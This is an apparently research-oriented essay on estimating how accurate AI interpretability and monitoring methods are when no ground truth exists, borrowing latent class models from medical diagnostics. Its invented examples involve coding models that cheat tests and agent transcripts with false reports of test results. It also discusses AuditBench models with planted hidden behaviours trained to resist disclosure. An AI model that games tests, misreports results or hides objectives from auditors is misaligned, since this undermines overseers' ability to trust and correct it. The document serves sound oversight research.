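Agreement between methods is more persuasive when they rely on different data and assumptions. A catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations from the German research centre DFKI cites a warning by Kumar and colleagues that checking one method against another can spread biases that both share. A probe and an oracle trained on the same planted models could easily share such a bias, but this is less likely for a probe and a behavioural audit by people who have never seen those models.

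## Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

Counting disagreements between two methods can't show how many errors each one makes. But with a third method or a second group of models, evaluators can sometimes estimate each method's sensitivity and specificity without knowing which models have the target condition. They fit a latent class model, which treats each case's true status as unobserved, to find the prevalence and error rates that best reproduce the results.

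### Counting the unknowns

In an invented example, a linear probe and a behavioural audit each classify 1,000 coding models by whether they have learned to cheat their tests. Both methods flag 338 models, only the probe flags 182, only the audit flags 102, and neither flags the other 378. Because the four counts must add up to 1,000, only three can vary independently, but the evaluators have five unknowns, namely the prevalence and each method's sensitivity and specificity.

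Very different accounts therefore fit the counts exactly:

| Account | Prevalence | Probe's sensitivity and specificity | Audit's sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods err | 60% | 80% and 90% | 70% and 95% |
| The probe never errs | 52% | 100% and 100% | 65% and 79% |
| The audit never errs | 44% | 77% and 68% | 100% and 100% |

All three accounts rely on conditional independence, which means that among models with the same true status, the probe's result does not help predict the audit's. Testing more models from the same group, however many, would not help the evaluators choose between the accounts.

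A second group of models can help. Suppose the 1,000 models (group A) learned to code on tasks whose tests were easy to cheat, and another 2,000 models (group B) learned on similar tasks after someone repaired the tests.

| Results | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 338 | 121 |
| Only probe positive | 182 | 219 |
| Only audit positive | 102 | 109 |
| Both negative | 378 | 1,551 |
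| **Total** | 1,000 | 2,000 |

If the probe never erred, the audit's sensitivity would be 65 per cent in group A and 36 per cent in group B. If the audit never erred, the probe's specificity would be 68 per cent in group A and 88 per cent in group B. So if each method has the same error rates in both groups, both methods must have made errors.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two such groups are enough. Each group provides three free numbers, giving six in total for six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates). The result requires that prevalence differ between the groups, that each test have the same error rates in both, and that the tests be conditionally independent. They considered conditional independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

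The same count works for other designs, if error rates are the same in every group:

| Methods | Groups | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

Having enough free numbers is necessary but not sufficient to estimate accuracy. For example, if groups A and B had the same prevalence, group B would only repeat group A's three equations.

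### Solving the two-group example

The solution uses a quantity called Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A method's J is the rate at which it flags models with the condition minus the rate at which it flags models without it. J is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that flags models at random. The calculation below uses equations from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026), with d as group A's prevalence minus group B's.

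1. The probe flags 52 per cent of group A and 17 per cent of group B. Its error rates are the same in both, so the difference comes entirely from prevalence, and 0.35 = J(probe) × d. The audit flags 44 and 11.5 per cent, so 0.325 = J(audit) × d.
2. The covariance of the two methods is the share of models that both flag, minus the share expected if their results were unrelated. In group A it is 0.338 − 0.52 × 0.44 = 0.1092, and in group B it is 0.0605 − 0.17 × 0.115 = 0.04095. Under conditional independence, each covariance equals J(probe) × J(audit) × p(1 − p), where p is the group's prevalence.
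3. Multiplying the two differences from step 1 gives J(probe) × J(audit) × d² = 0.11375. Dividing each covariance by this number removes the J values, leaving p(1 − p) = 0.96d² in group A and 0.36d² in group B.
4. Subtracting one of these equations from the other shows that the two prevalences add up to 1 − 0.6d. Group A's prevalence is therefore (1 + 0.4d) ÷ 2. Putting this back into its equation gives 4d² = 1, so d is either 0.5 or −0.5.
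5. If d is 0.5, the prevalences are 60 and 10 per cent, J is 0.7 for the probe, and J is 0.65 for the audit. The probe's false positive rate is 0.52 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10, so its specificity is 90 per cent and its sensitivity is 80 per cent. The same calculation gives the audit 95 per cent specificity and 70 per cent sensitivity.

The other solution, d = −0.5, fits just as well. It has prevalences of 40 and 90 per cent. The probe has 10 per cent sensitivity and 20 per cent specificity, and the audit has 5 per cent sensitivity and 30 per cent specificity. This is the first solution with the labels "cheats" and "does not cheat" swapped. The swap changes none of the counts, so no amount of data can exclude this solution.

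Evaluators must exclude the mirror image by assuming that at least one method is better than chance. Hui and Walter considered this assumption reasonable for a standard medical test of any practical value. It is usually reasonable for interpretability methods too, but evaluators should check it on cases where the mechanism is known, since exact patching did worse than chance on one planted circuit.

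Hui and Walter tried their approach on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from studies of 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 people at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the school district group and 71.7 per cent of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the newer Tine test missed 3.1 per cent. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0 per cent and the Tine test missed 3.3 per cent.

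This agreement is encouraging, but the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study and can't be used to check specificity. Two skin tests also seem more likely to share errors than an X-ray and a blood test.

### Three methods on one group

With three methods, evaluators need only one group, so they don't have to assume that error rates are equal across groups. Pepe and Janes derived formulas for this case in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (2005) and published them in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007).

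The formulas come from two facts about methods with conditionally independent results. Such methods agree more often than chance only because they all depend on the true status. If true status is 1 for models with the condition and 0 for the others, its variance is p(1 − p), and changing it from 0 to 1 raises a method's chance of a positive result by J. The covariance of methods 1 and 2 is therefore

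c12 = p(1 − p) × J1 × J2,

and likewise for the other two pairs. For the three-way association, evaluators take each method's result (1 or 0) minus its average, multiply the three differences for each model, and average the products. This gives

t = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × J1 × J2 × J3.

Dividing t by the square root of the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

V = t ÷ √(c12 × c13 × c23) = (1 − 2p) ÷ √(p(1 − p)).

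It follows that p(1 − p) = 1 ÷ (4 + V²), which gives the prevalence. The pairs then give each J. For method 1,

J1² × p(1 − p) = c12 × c13 ÷ c23.

A method's sensitivity is the share of models it flags plus J × (1 − p), and its false positive rate is that share minus J × p.

Suppose that evaluators add an activation oracle and run all three methods on 5,000 further models. The numbers are again invented.

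| Methods | Share of models that all of them flag |
|---|---|
| Probe | 24% |
| Audit | 18% |
| Oracle | 20% |
| Probe and audit | 11.6% |
| Probe and oracle | 10.4% |
| Audit and oracle | 8.8% |
| All three | 6.76% |

The covariances are 0.0728 for the probe and audit, 0.056 for the probe and oracle, and 0.052 for the audit and oracle. The three-way association is 0.02184, so V is 1.5 and p(1 − p) is 1 ÷ 6.25, or 0.16. The prevalence is therefore 20 per cent, or 80 per cent in the mirror-image solution. For the probe, J² is (0.0728 × 0.056 ÷ 0.052) ÷ 0.16 = 0.49, so J is 0.7. Its sensitivity is 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 80 per cent, and its false positive rate is 0.24 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. The oracle has 60 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity.

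Pepe and Janes were puzzled that the prevalence depends only on V, with no further effect from how often each test is positive. One explanation is that V equals the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the distribution of the unseen true status. V is large when few models have the condition, because the distribution is then very lopsided, and zero when half of them have it.

The formulas treat any agreement between methods as evidence of accuracy, even when it has another cause. A method unrelated to the condition would have an estimated sensitivity equal to the share of models it flags, and agreement with other methods raises the estimate above that share. There are seven free numbers and seven unknowns, which leaves no data to test whether the agreement has another cause. Pepe and Janes applied the formulas to three hearing tests and estimated that 54 per cent of people had a hearing impairment,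 although a gold standard put the figure at 42 per cent.

The latent class is whatever condition best explains the agreement, which may not be the one evaluators had in mind. If the probe, the audit and the oracle all respond to failed tests, the model will estimate how well they detect failed tests. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) faces a similar problem when it combines scores from language models. After separating the factors behind the scores, it still needs an extra assumption to decide which factor is quality and which is something like length.

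### Many raters

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for any number of raters and answers. They used it on five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery. Each rater has a table that gives, for every true category, the probability of each answer. The EM algorithm (short for expectation-maximisation) estimates these tables in a loop:

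1. Guess the probability that each case has the condition, for example from a majority vote.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were fractions of cases, and calculate the prevalence and each rater's error rates from them.
3. Use these rates to recalculate each case's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the three-method example, comparing the probe with the majority gives the probe an estimated sensitivity of 88 per cent. This is too high, partly because the probe's own vote helps to decide the majority. The loop then lowers the estimate to 80 per cent. It also estimates the probability that each model is a cheat, which is 93 per cent for a model that the probe and the audit flag but the oracle clears, and 22 per cent for a model that only the probe flags.

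Error rates estimated with a latent class model can differ greatly from those based on majority voting. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers independently looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. When the majority reading was taken as correct, the readers missed about 15, 25 and 16 per cent of cases. The latent class estimates were about 24, 36 and 25 per cent.

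Extra raters also make it possible to test the model's fit. With four raters and one group, there are six more free numbers than unknowns, and a poor fit can show that an assumption is wrong. Walter and Irwig recommend three to five raters as a compromise between information and computation, although computation is much less of a constraint now than in 1988.

### Language models as judges

AI researchers already use latent class models to evaluate judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Judges need some check, since *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) found that only 14 of 61 papers using them to study models' uncertainty had compared their judge with people.

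*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results. It used a simplified Dawid and Skene model to combine the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions. This method gives each language model a single reliability and assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. The combined answers were right 76.9 per cent of the time, 2.0 percentage points above the best single model. Weights learned from labelled questions did not do significantly better.

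Good combined answers are not enough for an evaluator of interpretability methods, because they don't require accurate error rates. Rozza and colleagues caution that their estimated reliabilities need not equal the models' true probabilities of being right. They also prove that with three or more options, the reliabilities can be identifiable even if every model does worse than chance, so there is no mirror-image solution to exclude. This doesn't help with yes-or-no results, which have only two options.

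In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) compared estimated error rates with human labels. They asked seven open models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, and repeated each question ten times. The seven models, three prompts and two question sets (one easier, one harder) gave 42 settings and 52,500 judgements in total.

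Repeating a question added little information. On the easier set, ten judgements from the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent class model that treated repeated judgements as independent gave 95 per cent intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, but none of the 42 intervals contained the rate calculated from human labels. Adding a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgements raised the share of intervals containing that rate to 90 per cent on the easier set and 57 per cent on the harder one. Asking an oracle one question ten times would likewise not be equivalent to using ten methods.

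The improved model's accuracy depended strongly on J. Its estimates of the share of correct answers were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points when a judge's J was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when J was below 0.2. The assumption that excludes the mirror image was false in seven settings, where J was zero or negative.

A few human labels can correct much of this. In three settings with a J of about 0.16, revealing the true answers for five to seven items cut the average error in the estimated share from 28.6 to 3.0 points. Zhang and Martinez note that they chose these items in proportion to the true answers, which exaggerates the benefit. The labels did not improve judgements about individual items.

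Labels are essential when there are too few judges. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fits Dawid and Skene's model to only two language models. Two judges alone would leave too many unknowns, so the study uses 400 human labels to constrain the fit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few labels with limits on how bad a judge can be, which makes the estimates more precise but slightly biased.

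*AGORA* (2026), which proposes an alternative to Dawid and Skene's model, reports that their model needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) argues that language-model judges often violate the conditional independence that Dawid and Skene's model assumes, because they share training data, architectures and prompts.

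No paper on arXiv appears to have fitted a latent class model to interpretability methods. Perhaps the closest is *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which reports sensitivity and specificity for interventions on language models that assess medical messages, but calculates them as ordinary proportions. An evaluator who tried the latent class approach would therefore have to borrow most of the design decisions from medicine.

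### Choosing groups, thresholds, sample size and priors

The groups should differ as much as possible in prevalence and as little as possible in anything that affects the methods' accuracy. Veterinary researchers often look for natural divisions. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* separates cattle on New Zealand's North and South Islands, because few animals move between them and infection rates differ. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests* compares livestock from pastoralist and other communities in Tanzania. It defends the assumption of equal accuracy on the grounds that the animals were mostly of similar breeds and all samples went through the same testing protocols.

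Training environments could provide a similar division for language models, as in the example with repaired tests. A developer would need to argue that cheats are equally easy to detect in both groups. They might not be if tests that are easier to cheat on also produce more blatant cheats, which would be a spectrum effect.

Researchers can divide a population themselves when it has no natural division. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) proposes using a statistical model to split a single population in two. Hanada and Futami split cases by the score of a separate classifier, but warn that high and low scores don't guarantee different prevalences. Their approach also requires the raters' error rates to be the same at every score, which is a strong assumption because cases with high scores may be the obvious ones.

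A large difference in prevalence between the groups makes the estimates much more precise. In the example, prevalences of 60 and 10 per cent give standard errors of 2.4 percentage points for the probe's sensitivity and 1.0 point for its specificity. If group B's prevalence were 40 per cent instead of 10, both would be about 4.2 points.

Evaluators should use the same threshold for a method in every group. To do this when they combined two existing studies, Hui and Walter had to reclassify the skin reactions in one by the criteria of the other. Evaluators should also avoid a threshold so strict that the method flags almost nothing, because the method's J would then be close to zero and the data would contain little information about its errors.

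Estimating accuracy from agreement requires a larger sample than estimating it from known answers. If evaluators knew which of the 3,000 models were cheats, the standard error for the probe's sensitivity would fall from 2.4 to 1.4 points. Lacking this knowledge reduces precision about as much as discarding two-thirds of the models would.

Precision also falls quickly with smaller samples. With 50 models in group A and 100 in group B, a 95 per cent interval for the probe's sensitivity would run from roughly 59 to 100 per cent, and AuditBench has fewer models than that. The method therefore seems better suited to claims about transcripts, which developers have in large numbers, than to claims about whole models.

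Rare conditions make this worse. In Walter and Irwig's X-ray example, about 5 per cent of the men, some 90, had the condition. The standard errors for the readers' miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points, despite a sample of almost 1,700.

Researchers who use Bayesian methods must also choose priors, which express their beliefs about the unknowns before seeing the data. *No Gold Standard Estimation of the Sensitivity and Specificity*, a study of tests for the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, treats every sensitivity from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely but allows only specificities above 50 per cent. The same limit would rule out the mirror image in the probe and audit example, where the specificities are 20 and 30 per cent.

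Such a limit can also exclude a judge's true accuracy. With one prompt, the smallest judge that Zhang and Martinez tested accepted 79 per cent of wrong answers, but it accepted right answers slightly more often, so it was still better than chance. Requiring specificity to exceed 50 per cent would exclude this judge, whose specificity was 21 per cent, but requiring only that J be positive would not.

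Priors matter most when the data can't determine the answer. With one group and two methods, an evaluator who trusts the probe will arrive at the account in which the probe never errs, and one who trusts the audit will arrive at the opposite account. Evaluators should therefore repeat the analysis with several reasonable priors and report how much the answer changes.

### Whether planted and natural models can share error rates

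Evaluators can use planted models as the second group and make the prevalence in that group as high as they like. The calculation then requires each method to detect planted and natural cases equally well, which is doubtful because narrow training can leave traces that natural models lack.

Suppose that group A consists of planted models and that the results are the same as before. The natural models in group B have a prevalence of 10 per cent, but the probe's sensitivity on them is only 50 per cent and the audit's is 40 per cent. The specificities are unchanged. Among 2,000 natural models, both methods would then flag 49, only the probe would flag 231, only the audit would flag 121, and neither would flag 1,599. An evaluator who assumed equal error rates would get these estimates:

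| | True value for natural models | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 2.9% |
| Probe's sensitivity | 50% | 81% |
| Audit's sensitivity | 40% | 71% |
| Probe's specificity | 90% | 88% |
| Audit's specificity | 95% | 93% |

The evaluator would conclude that cheating is rare and that both methods are good at detecting it. The estimates reproduce all eight counts exactly, so the evaluator could not tell from the fit that anything is wrong.

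It is safer for evaluators to measure each method's error rates directly on the planted models, then check whether those rates could explain the results on natural models. The natural group provides three independent numbers, and only its prevalence is unknown, so two numbers remain as a check. In the example, the probe's positive results imply a prevalence of 5.7 per cent and the audit's imply 5.4 per cent. At a prevalence of about 5.5 per cent, the two methods should have about 71 flagged models in common, but they have only 49. This mismatch suggests that some error rate differs between the planted and natural models or that the methods share errors, but it doesn't show which.

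A third, more direct method is to fit the planted and natural groups separately and compare their error rates. Each fit has seven free numbers for seven unknowns. The comparison still requires conditional independence within each group and a sample large enough to reveal a difference.

Researchers planning a trial of a cattle tuberculosis vaccine faced the same choice, because a test might perform differently in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* estimates that assuming equal error rates would halve the required sample from about 80,000 to 40,000. But if the rates differed, this gain would be spurious, and the shared estimates would be too high for one group and too low for the other. The paper therefore recommends planning to estimate the rates separately unless researchers are confident the rates are similar.

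The same advice applies to interpretability. Evaluators can more safely assume a shared specificity than a shared sensitivity, provided that the clean controls were trained in much the same way as the natural models. To estimate sensitivity, they would do better to look for two groups of natural models with different prevalences and leave the planted models out of the fit.

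## Allowing for errors the methods share

Every latent class estimate so far has assumed that the methods' errors are conditionally independent. This is hard to believe because interpretability methods often have so much in common. If two methods tend to make the same mistakes, those mistakes will count as evidence that both are accurate under a model that assumes independence.

Statisticians measure shared errors with the covariance from the previous section, calculated separately for cases with and without the target condition. Among cases with the condition, the covariance is the fraction that both methods flag minus the product of their sensitivities, so it is positive if the methods tend to miss the same cases. Among the other cases, a positive covariance means that the methods tend to wrongly flag the same ones.

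### Why methods fail on the same cases

In AuditBench, a benchmark of models with planted behaviours, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each read activations from 50 generic investigation prompts. If none of the prompts triggers a behaviour, all three tools may have little to find. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues report that none of the tools that used the model's internals helped the investigator discover it. With automated user sampling, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another. The models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on this.

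Methods applied to similar prompts can still produce different results. On a model sceptical about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded much more often with the oracle than with the autoencoder.

The tools in AuditBench also had the same user. Petri's summaries of one model directly described its planted behaviour, escalating enthusiasm, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy. They could misread similar evidence from an autoencoder or an oracle in the same way. Methods that use the same language model to label autoencoder entries or describe activations can share that model's mistakes. Using a different language model for each method may not remove the problem, since language models often share training data and architectures.

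Even methods with nothing in common can share errors, because some cases are harder than others. In medicine, severe infections are often easier to detect than mild ones, as Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Suppose that half the deceptive transcripts in a study are blatant and half are subtle, and that two unrelated methods each detect 95 per cent of the blatant ones and 45 per cent of the subtle ones. Both methods will miss 0.25 per cent of the blatant transcripts and 30.25 per cent of the subtle ones, or about 15 per cent overall. Each method has an overall sensitivity of 70 per cent, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, both would miss only 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3).

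Difficulty varied a lot in AuditBench. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against disclosure, and 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training.

False positives can coincide for similar reasons. Keddie and colleagues note that other parasites may cause false positives on several diagnostic tests for the same infection. Similarly, honest reports of failed tests could cause false positives from both a probe and an oracle.

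### A wrong model that fits perfectly

In an invented example, evaluators apply three methods to 10,000 transcripts from a coding agent, 2,000 of which contain a false report of test results. A probe and an activation oracle read the same activations, and a text monitor, which is a language model, reads only the transcript. Each method has 70 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity.

The monitor's errors are independent of the others'. The probe's and the oracle's errors are correlated, with a covariance of 0.10 (a correlation of about 0.48) among transcripts with a false report and 0.03 (about 0.33) among the rest. The probe and the oracle therefore both miss 19 per cent of the false reports (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.10).

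| Methods that flag the transcript | False report | No false report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 826 | 32 | 858 |
| Probe and oracle, but not monitor | 354 | 288 | 642 |
| Monitor and one of the others | 308 | 96 | 404 |
| Only the probe or only the oracle | 132 | 864 | 996 |
| Only the monitor | 266 | 672 | 938 |
| None | 114 | 6,048 | 6,162 |
| **Total** | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

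The evaluators see only the totals and apply the formulas for three independent methods. Each method flags 22 per cent of transcripts. The covariance over all transcripts is 0.1016 between the probe and the oracle, and 0.0576 between the monitor and each of the other two. The three-way association is 0.0275. These figures give the following estimates.

| | True value | Estimate assuming independence |
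|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity of the probe and of the oracle | 70% | 86% |
| Specificity of the probe and of the oracle | 90% | 94% |
| Monitor's sensitivity | 70% | 58% |
| Monitor's specificity | 90% | 87% |
| False reports that the probe and oracle both miss | 19% | 2% |

The three methods are equally accurate, but the one with independent errors now looks worst. Evaluators who dropped it would lose the method that best compensates for the others. Even if they knew that every method had a sensitivity of 70 per cent, assuming independent errors would lead them to expect the probe and oracle to both miss 9 per cent of false reports, less than half the true figure.

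The fitted model's probabilities for individual transcripts are wrong too. When the probe and oracle flag a transcript but the monitor doesn't, the fitted probability of a false report is 96 per cent, but only 55 per cent of such transcripts have one. When only the monitor flags a transcript, the fitted probability is 3 per cent and the true share is 28 per cent.

No test of fit can reveal this, because the estimates reproduce every count exactly. A larger sample would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong answer. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* says that the formulas for three tests clearly have no basis when conditional independence fails.

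Shared errors also make combinations of methods less useful. If evaluators flag a transcript whenever the probe or the oracle does, they catch 81 per cent of false reports, whereas they would catch 91 per cent if the errors were independent. If they require both to flag it, the false positive rate is 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) describe both effects for veterinary tests in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*.

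### Trying to detect shared errors from the fit

Evaluators can include the covariances in the model as further unknowns. Vacek extended Hui and Walter's model in this way in 1985. Each pair of methods can have two covariances, one for each true status. With four methods, six degrees of freedom remain after evaluators estimate the prevalence and error rates, but there are 12 possible covariances, so they must choose which ones to include.

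Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong form of dependence between tests can bias estimates of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit the data may not reveal which form is right.

One common statistical model of shared errors gives each case a hidden level of difficulty that affects several tests. Another assumes that tests always classify some cases correctly and can make errors on the rest. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) reports that in earlier simulations it was very hard to tell these two models apart with ten tests or fewer. Few interpretability studies are likely to have more than ten methods that address the same question.

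A poor fit can also point to the wrong pair of methods. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, of which tests 1 and 2 shared errors among people with the disease. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and covariance. They fitted a model that assumed independence and compared each pair's observed correlation with the model's prediction.

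This check flagged tests 1 and 2 in only 12.1 per cent of data sets, but it flagged tests 3 and 4, which shared no errors, in 64.9 per cent.

In one of their settings, all four tests had 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, so with independent errors every pair would have agreed on 82 per cent of cases. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87 per cent. The model accounted for most of this increase by overestimating those tests' sensitivities, and its other estimates shifted too. It then predicted 79 per cent agreement between tests 3 and 4, although the observed figure was still 82 per cent. An analyst would see an unexplained excess of agreement between tests 3 and 4, which had no shared errors.

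The check did identify the right pair in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. But evaluators who don't know how accurate their methods are can't tell whether they are in such a setting.

Across all the simulations, assuming independence led to overestimates of the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and in some data sets by about 40. The 95 per cent intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18 per cent of the time, and about 5 per cent with 5,000 people, because the larger samples narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

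Overall tests of fit are somewhat more useful, because they only have to show that something is wrong. In the same simulations, the two standard tests detected a problem in 64.5 and 67.5 per cent of data sets, but in only 42.1 and 50.7 per cent of those with 500 people. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about small samples in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*.

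One warning sign of shared errors is that the methods all agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, but a model that assumed independence predicted 49. A model that allowed the four blood tests to share errors among both infected and uninfected patients predicted 65. It also lowered the estimated specificity of one blood test from 87 to 76 per cent.

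### How much harm the independence assumption does

Keddie and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. They simulated 500 patients, half of them infected, and five tests modelled on the melioidosis study. Four were blood tests with 65 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity for a typical patient. The fifth, a bacterial culture, had 65 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, and its errors were independent of the others'. The blood tests shared errors among infected patients, uninfected patients, both groups or neither, and the researchers generated 1,000 data sets for each possibility.

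When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients only, assuming independence made the culture's specificity look too low. The 95 per cent intervals for that specificity contained the true value in 8.3 per cent of data sets, compared with 96.9 per cent under the correct model. As in the coding example, the test with independent errors was rated too low because it disagreed with a group of tests that shared errors.

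Treating the culture as a gold standard lowered the estimated specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points, and none of the intervals contained the true value, even when the tests shared no errors. Keddie and colleagues conclude that assuming that imperfect tests are independent is still much better than assuming that one of them is perfect.

The coding example mostly follows the same pattern. If the evaluators treated the probe as perfect, they would estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 48 per cent, which is further from the true 70 per cent than the 58 per cent they get by assuming independence. They would estimate the oracle's sensitivity at 68 per cent, which is nearly right, but only because the errors it shares with the probe happen to offset the probe's other errors.

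Shared errors sometimes do little harm. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that when a patient characteristic affects two tests at once, ignoring the dependence generally causes little bias, even if the characteristic has a moderate effect. In one part of *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues simulated four HIV tests, two of which shared errors, and the estimates were unbiased even when the model assumed independence. The other two tests detected more than 99 per cent of infections, which probably helped to establish the true status of most patients. Evaluators of interpretability methods seldom have anything that accurate to rely on.

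### Remedies and what they cost

Evaluators who know how their methods work can choose the pairs most likely to share errors and add dependence terms for them. Okkaoglu and colleagues tested this in 36 scenarios with 1,250 data sets each, based on tests for HIV, leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis and on Keddie and colleagues' simulations. Adding the right terms greatly reduced the bias, but this approach needed a lot of data. In the tuberculosis setting, with 2,000 patients, even the model that had generated the data overestimated one test's sensitivity by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The bias was much smaller with 5,000 patients.

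Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors among infected patients even when researchers are unsure whether such errors exist, because doing so reduced efficiency by at most 2 per cent when there were none. Allowing for them among uninfected patients as well was less reliable, and between 3 and 13 per cent of those fits failed to converge properly.

Modelling the dependence between methods in the wrong way can be worse than ignoring it. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares the widely used model, which gives each case one hidden difficulty, with a more flexible model that gives each pair of tests its own correlation. When the correlations differed greatly between pairs, the simpler model sometimes did worse than assuming independence. Such differences seem likely in interpretability,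 where a probe and an oracle might share many errors with each other but few with a behavioural audit.

If evaluators don't know which methods share errors, they can include a dependence term for every pair and use a shrinkage prior, which pulls each term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. In Okkaoglu and colleagues' simulations, this worked about as well as knowing the right terms when errors were shared only among people with the disease. When errors were shared both among people with the disease and among those without it, the approach detected only about 13 per cent of the true dependencies in samples of 2,000, and 22 per cent of all fits in that setting failed to converge.

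Priors can also make up for having too few methods. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that classical methods need at least four tests to estimate dependence and proposes a Bayesian approach for studies with fewer. But the prior may then largely determine the answer, as it does with two methods and one group.

**Bounds.** Evaluators can instead report every answer consistent with their data and assumptions. In the coding example, suppose the only assumptions are that the monitor's errors are independent of the others' and that the covariance between the probe and oracle is zero or positive. Each value in the middle column below can then reproduce the counts exactly, but some combinations of values cannot.

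| | Range that fits the data | Range if the monitor's specificity is 88 to 92% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10 to 38% | 11 to 28% |
| Sensitivity of the probe and of the oracle | 48 to 86% | 63 to 80% |
| Specificity of the probe and of the oracle | 85 to 94% | 85 to 94% |
| Monitor's sensitivity | 58 to 100% | 58 to 100% |
| False reports that the probe and oracle both miss | 2 to 43% | 9 to 26% |

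Assuming independence gives the most favourable estimates in the range for the probe and oracle, and the least favourable for the monitor. The probe's estimated sensitivity of 86 per cent is therefore the highest value the data allow.

The last column shows how evaluators can narrow the range. They could estimate the monitor's specificity by running it on transcripts known to contain no false report, which are usually easier to obtain than confirmed false reports. They could then calculate the probe's sensitivity using the correction by Staquet and colleagues, with the monitor as the reference standard.

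If the monitor's specificity is 90 per cent, the correction gives (0.22 × 0.90 − 0.114) ÷ (0.22 − 0.10), or 70 per cent. The calculation doesn't use the oracle's results, so errors the oracle shares with the probe don't affect it, but errors shared by the monitor and probe do. For example, if both tended to miss subtle false reports, with a covariance of 0.05, the correction would give 78 per cent.

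**A verified subsample.** The most dependable remedy, when possible, is to check the true status of some cases. According to the NIH, a follow-up paper by Albert and Dodd showed that verifying even a small percentage of cases against a gold standard can make the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

In simulations of five tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, Koukounari and colleagues also found that bias fell substantially when they supplied the true status of 20 per cent of cases, and fell further when they supplied it for half. However, Cerullo and colleagues found a mistake in the code for the model that assigns each case a hidden difficulty, so the results for that model are unreliable.

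In the coding example, evaluators could start by checking a random 40 of the 938 transcripts that only the monitor flagged against the logs. If the errors were independent, they should find about one false report, but they would actually find about 11. This check would expose the mistaken assumption of independence, which no test of fit could detect, but it isn't possible for hidden objectives because there is no log to check.

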